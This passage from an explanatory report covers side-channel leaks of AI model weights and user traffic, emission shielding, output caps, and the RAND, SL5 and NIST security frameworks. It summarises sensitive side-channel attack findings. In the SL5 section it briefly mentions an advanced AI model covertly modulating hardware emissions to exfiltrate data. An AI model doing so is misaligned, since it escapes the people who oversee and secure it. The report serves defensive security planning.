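| Song and colleagues | One server, separate GPUs | Relative length of answers, 0.99 correlation; whether the model refused, up to 95.5% | Separate memory controllers, or uniform memory use |

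These results depend on favorable conditions. In the two studies that identified models, the attacks chose among 20 models that had already been recorded, so they would not work on a secret model. When Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained their classifier at one cloud provider and tested it at another, accuracy fell to 72 percent, still far above the 5 percent expected from guessing. Their token counts come from only 20 prompts to one small model. The attack by Song and colleagues failed on about a third of new victim processes, and a production serving system with irregular bursts of traffic did not leak measurably. Their attack works only if the model keeps sending data to main memory.

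Newer GPUs can be less safe. The *Behind Bars* attacks on language models worked on the H100 and H200 but not on the older A100, where starting a step doesn't cause the delay. NVIDIA presents MIG as a basis for sharing a GPU under confidential computing, but Gu, Levine and colleagues couldn't test that combination because NVIDIA had not yet released the software for it.

None of these attacks recovered weights. As with encrypted traffic, the delays depend mainly on the model's design and the amount of text, and hardly at all on the values of the weights.

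Adiletta and Sunar (2025), in *Spill The Beans*, used an ordinary processor's shared cache to work out which tokens, or pieces of text, a language model was handling. They recovered up to 90 percent of a random secret key in one attempt, according to the Hackster article *Spill The Beans Leans on Cache Side-Channel Attacks to Leak Secrets*. Their technique requires the attacker and the victim to share pages of memory, so an outsider who has no copy of a secret model would struggle to use it against that model. Operators can prevent page sharing or divide the cache, though Adiletta and Sunar warn that such measures often slow a system too much or are hard to deploy.

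### Reserving the whole machine

All the attacks by one customer on another start with the attacker's software running on the victim's machine. If one organization reserves the whole server, outsiders can't run software on it, so they can't exploit shared caches, memory or power meters. Reserving a single GPU is not enough, because the other GPUs in the server may use the same main memory.

This measure costs little for frontier models. Jin and colleagues explain that cloud companies began sharing GPUs to lower their prices. Sharing saves money when a job is too small to fill a GPU, and Gu, Levine and colleagues likewise expect customers to use partitions mainly for light loads. A frontier model needs many GPUs, and its developer can usually keep them busy. The leaks matter more for small models and for companies that rent part of a machine.

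A reserved machine can still run software that its owner shouldn't trust. Malware could read a power meter, and so could an employee whose job gives access to the cluster but not to the weights. A company that lets customers run their own code should keep that code off the servers that hold the weights. Reserving a machine also doesn't stop anyone from timing its replies over the network, as Hertzbleed did.

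### Shielding, filters and added noise

A machine gives off physical emissions even when nobody shares it. Shielding and filters weaken the signal that leaves the machine, and added noise masks what remains. MIRI cites tests of enclosures built to NSA specification 94-106, which reduced radio signals between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz by about 100 decibels. Every 10 decibels cuts a signal's power to a tenth, so only about one ten-billionth of the power gets through. If noise outside the enclosure limits the attacker, Kocher's rule implies that an attack would need ten billion times as many traces, so Kraken's 2 million would become 20 quadrillion.

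Those tests did not involve AI racks, which are harder to enclose. MIRI calculates that a millimeter of steel provides far more shielding than necessary at 800 megahertz, but a rack needs large openings for cooling air, power cables and optical fibers, and radio waves can leak through them. MIRI therefore suggests a cheaper enclosure with metal mesh over the vents and sharp bends in the ducts, plus added noise to compensate for the weaker shielding.

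Power cables need filters because a chip's activity also affects the current it draws from outside. A filter has to let through the 50 or 60 hertz supply and block much higher frequencies. Commercial filters built to TEMPEST standards typically still let through kilohertz frequencies. An observer outside the building might then see how heavily the racks are working, much as Chaudhuri and colleagues did with a GPU's meter. Single multiplications happen far too fast to be seen this way.

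The Shannon–Hartley theorem sets an upper limit on how much information any such path can carry:

bits per second = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio)

A power cable with a bandwidth of 10 kilohertz can carry at most 10,000 bits per second if the signal and noise are equally strong, and about 67,000 if the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise. Adding noise lowers the limit, but it takes noise about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal to hold a radio path with a bandwidth of 1 gigahertz to 1,000 bits per second. The defender has to make the noise unpredictable so that an attacker can't subtract it. Because the defender knows the noise exactly, they can subtract it and listen for signals that shouldn't be there.

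MIRI estimates that the parts for eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks. Guards and inspections would cost extra. The estimate comes from three weeks of research, and MIRI recommends building a prototype and trying to defeat it before anyone relies on the design.

### What a limit of 5 kilobits per second protects

MIRI's design aims to limit leakage to a few kilobits per second rather than stop it entirely. MIRI calculates that at 5 kilobits per second, a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights (560 billion bits) would take over three years to leak. By the same arithmetic, a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 50 years.

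This figure is for a covert channel, in which a hidden sender transmits data deliberately. It applies only if someone has already put equipment or software inside the datacenter that can read the weights and transmit them efficiently. It does not measure how fast an ordinary server leaks its weights through a side channel.

MIRI's confidence in its defenses also depends on the adversary being a datacenter owner who is secretly breaking an agreement. Such an owner loses as soon as inspectors catch them once, so each extra layer of detection adds to the deterrent. Detection is less useful against theft, because a thief who gets the weights out keeps them even if the company discovers the theft the next day.

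The limit does not protect the key that decrypts the weights, because at 5 kilobits per second a hidden sender could transmit all 256 bits in about 0.05 seconds.

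## What weight-security frameworks require

Published guidance on protecting model weights covers emissions from datacenters fairly thoroughly, but it covers the encrypted traffic of public AI services much less. The guidance discussed here comes from RAND, the nonprofit SL5 Task Force and the US standards agency NIST, and is voluntary for private companies. RAND and the task force both recommend emission controls, but neither reports testing them against an attacker who uses neural networks.

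### Where emission controls begin in RAND's levels

In a 2024 report, RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights and scored how feasible each is for different classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score estimates the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic security. The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts differed especially widely on side channels. They also agreed less about state agencies than about amateurs and criminals, so the scores are least certain for the attackers best equipped to measure emissions.

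RAND's rule was to put each defense in the lowest security level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it guards against. Emission controls first appear at SL4, which suggests that RAND expected attacks that exploit emissions to come mainly from states. The levels are only a rough guide to RAND's expectations, because it also adjusted them in later rounds of consultation.

Published attacks only partly fit that expectation. Ramsay and Lohuis recovered encryption keys from a meter away with equipment that cost less than €200, which an amateur could afford, but getting that close to the right machine is harder. Research budgets can overstate what an attack would cost a state. As RAND points out, an agency that has already developed a tool can reuse it, so each further operation costs much less than the first.

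The table lists the RAND measures that bear most directly on side channels. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Measures that bear on side channels |
|---|---|
| SL1 | None aimed at emissions, sound or timing |
| SL2 | Hardware login keys; weights encrypted and kept only on servers |
| SL3 | No machines shared with other organizations; regular searches for unauthorized devices |
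| SL4 | Weights kept in a separate room, out of sight of windows and away from thin shared walls; no phones nearby; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Protection equal to that for Top Secret intelligence; noise and delays on outside connections; computing time that doesn't depend on the weights |

The SL3 rule against shared machines stops attacks by one cloud customer on another, although RAND lists it as a rule about storing weights. It covers machines that hold the weights or information critical to their security, such as encryption keys, so a company could still meet it while running less important models on shared GPUs.

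RAND cites the keyboard study by Harrison and colleagues as evidence that side channels are a real threat to passwords. The main protection it recommends at lower security levels is a hardware login token, such as a YubiKey. Roche's attack doesn't undermine this advice, because it requires the token itself. Restrictions on phones begin only at SL4. RAND's examples of rules for remote work, which start at SL2, include bans on sharing devices and using unprotected Wi-Fi, but don't include removing microphones from home offices.

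At SL4, RAND asks only for protection against "the simplest of TEMPEST attacks." Keeping the weights away from thin walls would make eavesdropping harder, but ModelSpy recovered model architectures from as far as six meters away, with some measurements taken through walls. RAND leaves fuller protection to SL5, where it refers to the building specifications for rooms that handle the US government's most sensitive intelligence, but does not require government accreditation.

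SL4 also includes confidential computing, provided the hardware withstands physical attacks. RAND noted in 2024 that the GPU versions did not. The TEE.fail attack has since shown why this condition matters, and Intel, AMD and Nvidia still don't promise protection against physical attacks. Turning on confidential computing in today's chips is therefore not enough for a laboratory to meet this part of SL4.

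For SL5, RAND proposes keeping the weights of models in use inside tamperproof devices similar to hardware security modules. The devices would run or fine-tune a model but never output its weights. RAND knew of no existing product that does this. RAND also asks for an enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. That standard has only four levels, so nobody can meet the requirement as written.

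### Timing that depends on the text

At SL5, RAND requires "constant inference time," by which it means only that computing time does not depend on the values of the weights. Eavesdroppers on encrypted chatbot traffic mostly exploit timing that depends on the text. A service could therefore meet RAND's definition and still reveal what a user is discussing, for example if speculative decoding makes predictable sentences arrive faster.

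The noise and delays that RAND recommends for outside connections might hide some of this timing, but they would not hide packet sizes, which usually revealed more than timing in the Whisper Leak tests. This omission follows from the report's scope, which is the theft of weights and not the privacy of users. It still matters for a laboratory whose researchers discuss unpublished work with a model over the internet.

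### An isolated network with shielded rooms

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, March 2026) has the most detailed requirements. Its publisher, the SL5 Task Force, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. This first version therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Later versions may add other measures.

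Thiergart and colleagues name side-channel attacks among the threats a laboratory must withstand. They mainly consider a company that is close to automating its own AI research and earns more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them. Such a company would put these models on a network with no connection to the internet. "Weight Enclaves" inside that network would hold the weights and the machines that use them. Each enclave would stay within one building and run only software that the company has tested and signed.

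Every computer on the isolated network must be in a "Red Zone," a room or building that follows the applicable parts of the US government's construction rules for intelligence facilities. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken enclosure. Windows are forbidden unless safety rules require them, in which case they must stay shut and block radio waves and light. The enclosure must also meet the Sound Group 3 or 4 standard for sound insulation.

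Thiergart and colleagues allow no wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video-conferencing equipment inside a Red Zone. This removes the easiest way to record typing, which is through a phone on the desk or call software on the computer. It also means staff can't work on the isolated network from home or a café, though they can use a remote office if the company builds it to the same rules. A hidden microphone would still be a danger, as it was in NSA's early work on teletypewriters.

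Thiergart and colleagues apply one subset of the government rules to companies that want to prevent theft of weights and keys, and another to companies that also want to prevent sabotage or the theft of research methods. They don't specify which rules belong to each subset, so it is unclear how much protection offices need, where typing, speech and screens reveal research methods far more readily than weights.

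The draft requires electromagnetic shielding around the Red Zone and a second layer around the racks that process the protected models. The rack enclosures must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels at all frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. The tests of such enclosures that MIRI cites began at 100 megahertz, so they don't confirm performance at lower frequencies. Thiergart and colleagues give two reasons for shielding racks: states can extract information from emissions, and an advanced AI model might create a covert channel by deliberately varying its hardware's emissions to send messages out.

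Red Zones also need dedicated power-conditioning equipment, which Thiergart and colleagues say prevents anyone from analyzing the power line. MIRI's findings suggest that this claim is too strong, because commercial filters may still let through enough signal to show how heavily the racks are loaded.

### Keys and the chips that hold them

The draft also requires accelerators to encrypt the data they send to one another, so that a probe on the connecting cable picks up only encrypted data. They must keep their keys in a secure element that the server's main processor can't read. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection to cover the computing cores and memory too, because the weights are unencrypted there during use.

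A secure element can still leak its key through timing or emissions, as Infineon's did for 14 years. The draft sets no limit on such leakage from an accelerator's key store. The company has to test a sample of the accelerators before accepting a delivery, but the specified tests check whether the chips block access to memory, prove their identity correctly and reject unsigned software, so a chip with a flaw like Infineon's could pass them all.

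Thiergart and colleagues' rule for links between buildings offers better protection against an undiscovered flaw because it requires at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers. An attacker who recovered the key from one device would still have to get past the other's encryption. This works only if the two products don't share a vulnerable component. Infineon's flawed software, for example, was in products from several companies.

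Some of the required hardware does not exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues warn that chip companies need years to add security features and that laboratories have to ask for them while a chip is still being designed. They cite one promising approach, a 2024 research design that keeps the server's main processor out of the trusted part of the system.

### A cap on outgoing data

The draft's last line of defense for the weights is a physical limit on how much data can leave an enclave over the network. The limit has to be built into the hardware, so it still works even if an intruder takes over the software or nobody notices the theft. Thiergart and colleagues leave each company to set the limit based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

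For example, to make the theft of a one-terabyte model take at least ten years, a company would have to limit the enclave's total output to about 25 kilobits per second, or roughly 3,200 characters of plain text per second. That might be enough for a group of researchers but not for a popular chatbot. To save capacity, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before the answers leave the enclave, or combining results there.

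In earlier proposals, RAND suggested that an SL4 network's output in a year should not exceed, for instance, 5 percent of the size of the weights. An isolated SL5 network could release up to 50 gigabytes a month across all forms of communication, after review by several people. At these rates, stealing a one-terabyte model would take 20 years at SL4, and 20 months at SL5 if the thief could get every transfer past the reviewers.

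RAND also advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the stored file, because a thief could round the weights to 4 bits each and might need only some of them. The 20 months then shrink to two, so the SL5 figure depends heavily on the reviewers. Some of the experts RAND consulted considered output limits in general extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought they would not work and would severely hamper legitimate use.

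A network cap doesn't limit side channels, because emissions leave the building without passing through the network. Like the limit in MIRI's design, it can't protect small secrets such as keys. At 25 kilobits per second, even a 2,000-character description of a training method takes less than a second to send.

The cap would also constrain how companies train models. Some train one model across several datacenters, which exchange large amounts of data during training. Under the draft, enclaves in different buildings can't be connected directly, and anything above the cap has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may make such training infeasible.

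### Unsettled limits and self-certification

Thiergart and colleagues leave several basic questions about emissions open, including whether racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding or could meet a weaker specification. They also haven't settled the TEMPEST classification of Red Zones or whether each enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Another open question is how to separate power, cooling and fire-suppression systems that several Red Zones share.

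A weaker specification might allow a cheaper enclosure like the one MIRI proposed. Sharing a power supply between two zones could weaken the protection, because equipment in the less protected zone might pick up traces of activity in the other.

It is also uncertain who should check the finished building. Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies it. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. It may not, because a manager who reports to the company may be under pressure to open a building on time, and few AI companies have the skills to measure emissions. Some organizations have also misdescribed their own protections, as Goodin found with confidential computing.

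A company that certifies itself may have nobody who has ever tried to read a secret from a server's emissions. Independent evaluators can also fail, but even those who missed the Infineon flaw for years had experience attacking chips.

### A 1992 memorandum and modern classifiers

The draft's emission rules rely on a 1992 US government memorandum, *NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92*, whose subtitle describes it as laboratory test requirements for electromagnetic emissions. The memorandum predates the GPU and the use of deep learning in side-channel attacks.

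The 1992 memorandum's age alone doesn't make it weak. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that by 1992 the US government had known about compromising emissions for about half a century, though the first unclassified discussion came only in 1985. Nevo also cited differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking ciphers. Academic researchers discovered it in the late 1980s, but IBM later revealed that it had known of the method since the mid-1970s, and that NSA had already known when IBM raised it. The memorandum's writers may therefore have known about attacks that outsiders discovered later. By the same reasoning, today's agencies may have methods that the 1992 limits weren't designed to stop.

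Better analysis reduces the benefit of shielding but can't eliminate it. Each 10 decibels of shielding makes an attacker collect about ten times as many recordings, if noise outside the enclosure limits the attack. The improvement from using a neural network on the AES_HD benchmark would offset about 14 decibels of shielding, and the roughly 500-fold improvement in the Bluetooth attack at 15 meters would offset about 27.

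| Shielding | Extra recordings needed | Extra recordings if a better method needs 500 times fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 decibels | 10 billion times as many | 20 million times as many |
| 70 decibels | 10 million times as many | 20,000 times as many |
| 50 decibels | 100,000 times as many | 200 times as many |

By this estimate, the full specification leaves an ample margin against the improvements published so far. A weaker one might not, so the undecided attenuation level matters more than the memorandum's age. The estimate is rough because it uses improvements measured on small chips, and nobody has shown that neural networks improve attacks on accelerators by a similar amount.

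No published experiment seems to have tested these limits directly. Thiergart and colleagues neither report one nor discuss classifiers trained on emissions. Researchers have measured models through drywall and glass, but not from outside an enclosure that meets the draft's specification. There also appear to be no tests of whether a neural network can recognize key presses through a wall with the required sound insulation. Such a test would be cheap compared with the building, since it needs only a keyboard, a microphone and a room that meets the standard.

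### Public services and links between offices

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues bars publicly accessible systems from the isolated network, so a company would have to serve customers from somewhere else, with models it considers less dangerous. This keeps attackers from reaching the most sensitive weights through a public service. The draft does not protect the traffic of public chatbots, so other rules would have to address attacks on customers, such as Whisper Leak and those that exploit shared caches.

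A company that plans to sell access to its best model can't follow the SL5 draft for that model. RAND, by contrast, includes public access among the settings it wants to secure. To that end, it proposes tamperproof devices that would let a company sell access to a model while keeping the weights sealed. The two approaches reflect different expectations of what the most capable models will be used for.

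Eavesdropping on traffic could also affect the isolated network. If researchers in San Francisco use a model in a datacenter elsewhere, their questions and its answers travel between the two buildings. The draft requires such links to be encrypted, and enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone to run through protected conduits with alarms. But it does not require the company to hide the size and timing of messages, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether long-distance links can be secured against states.

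An attacker who tapped such a link might therefore be able to recognize topics the way an eavesdropper on a public chatbot can. This would be harder, because many people's messages might be mixed together and an outsider couldn't use the same private model to collect training examples. The company could prevent the attack by sending data at a constant rate, as Carlini and Nasr proposed for public services. A link with a low traffic cap would suit this well, because filling it takes little dummy data.

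### NIST's draft on AI datacenters

NIST's draft, by Guo and Tomlinson, responds to the US government's AI Action Plan, which calls for new technical standards for high-security AI datacenters. The draft compares these datacenters with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, to find threats that the guidance misses. It lists model theft among the major ones.

Guo and Tomlinson mention side channels in their discussion of virtual machines, which let several customers share hardware. They warn that a malicious customer might break out of a virtual machine, and that side-channel attacks "could compromise the integrity of the AI workflow." Integrity normally means that nobody has altered the data or results. The GPU attacks in the previous section threatened confidentiality instead, because the attacker only watched what other customers were doing.

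The draft does not cover emissions that escape the building, because Guo and Tomlinson leave the building and its power and cooling systems to a related project. Any official requirements for shielding, filtered power or soundproofing would therefore have to come from that project. Guo and Tomlinson do note that some high-security datacenters can limit how fast data enters and leaves, much as RAND and the SL5 Task Force propose.

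NIST accepted comments on the draft until September 25, 2026. It describes the document as groundwork for later security guidelines, so specific advice on side channels could still follow.

### Research methods

Shielded racks and limits on outgoing data do little to protect research ideas, which are small and spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories. Someone can give an idea away in a short conversation or by leaving it visible on a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore adapted RAND's framework to what they call algorithmic insights, the methods that make models better or cheaper to train.

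The adapted framework has five security levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker, and lists 44 ways to steal an insight. A company first decides which insights to keep secret and from whom, and the framework then describes the security it would probably need. According to RAND, most leading AI developers may already have many of the measures at the lower levels.

This work is relevant to keyboard and screen attacks because it extends protection beyond the datacenter to the places where researchers write and talk. A company could shield its servers well and still lose a method because a researcher described it on a call from home. Protecting insights to the same standard as weights would mean moving much more of researchers' daily work into secure rooms, which would make that work considerably slower and less convenient.

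### Who has to follow the guidance

None of these documents binds a private AI company. RAND says its security levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The SL5 standard is an early draft that its authors expect to change significantly. Nongovernmental organizations can use NIST's publication voluntarily.

A company can still take on binding duties by contract. Thiergart and colleagues cite a 2019 US defense procurement clause, "Protection Against Compromising Emanations," which applies to a company only if it signs a defense contract containing it. A cloud provider or a customer with its own secrets could also write emission limits into an agreement, using the draft as a model.

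AI companies have also published voluntary policies that call for stronger security as models become more dangerous. RAND cited Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2023 policies as examples and found that such policies did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. It offered its security levels as a blueprint for those plans. Its finding does not cover the companies' later policies.

The industry has since helped shape the SL5 draft, whose acknowledgments name OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. Thiergart and colleagues caution that the people they thank don't necessarily endorse everything in the document. Their participation shows that security staff at these companies have considered measures such as shielded racks, but doesn't commit the companies to building any.

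A company using this guidance has to combine several documents, because each covers different leaks and locations. Strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. Nevo described security to Rodriguez and Harris as roughly a "weakest link kind of game," in which the most important defense to improve is the weakest one.

| Guidance | Does it name side channels? | Relevant leaks it addresses | Places it covers | Traffic of public AI services | Binding on private companies? |
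|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, weights (2024) | Yes | Emissions, eavesdropping, shared machines, timing that depends on the weights | Mainly where weights are stored and used, with some rules for offices and remote work | Covers public access, but not timing that depends on the text | No |
| SL5 draft (Thiergart and colleagues, 2026) | Yes | Radio emissions, power lines, sound, wireless devices | Datacenters and offices on an isolated network | Outside its scope | No |
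| NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) | Yes | Leaks between customers who share hardware | The datacenter's computing environment, but not the building | Describes the gateway that receives, routes and monitors requests | No |
| RAND, research methods (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, 2026) | Adapts the 2024 framework, which does | Conversations and visible screens | Wherever research knowledge is kept or discussed | Not its subject | No |
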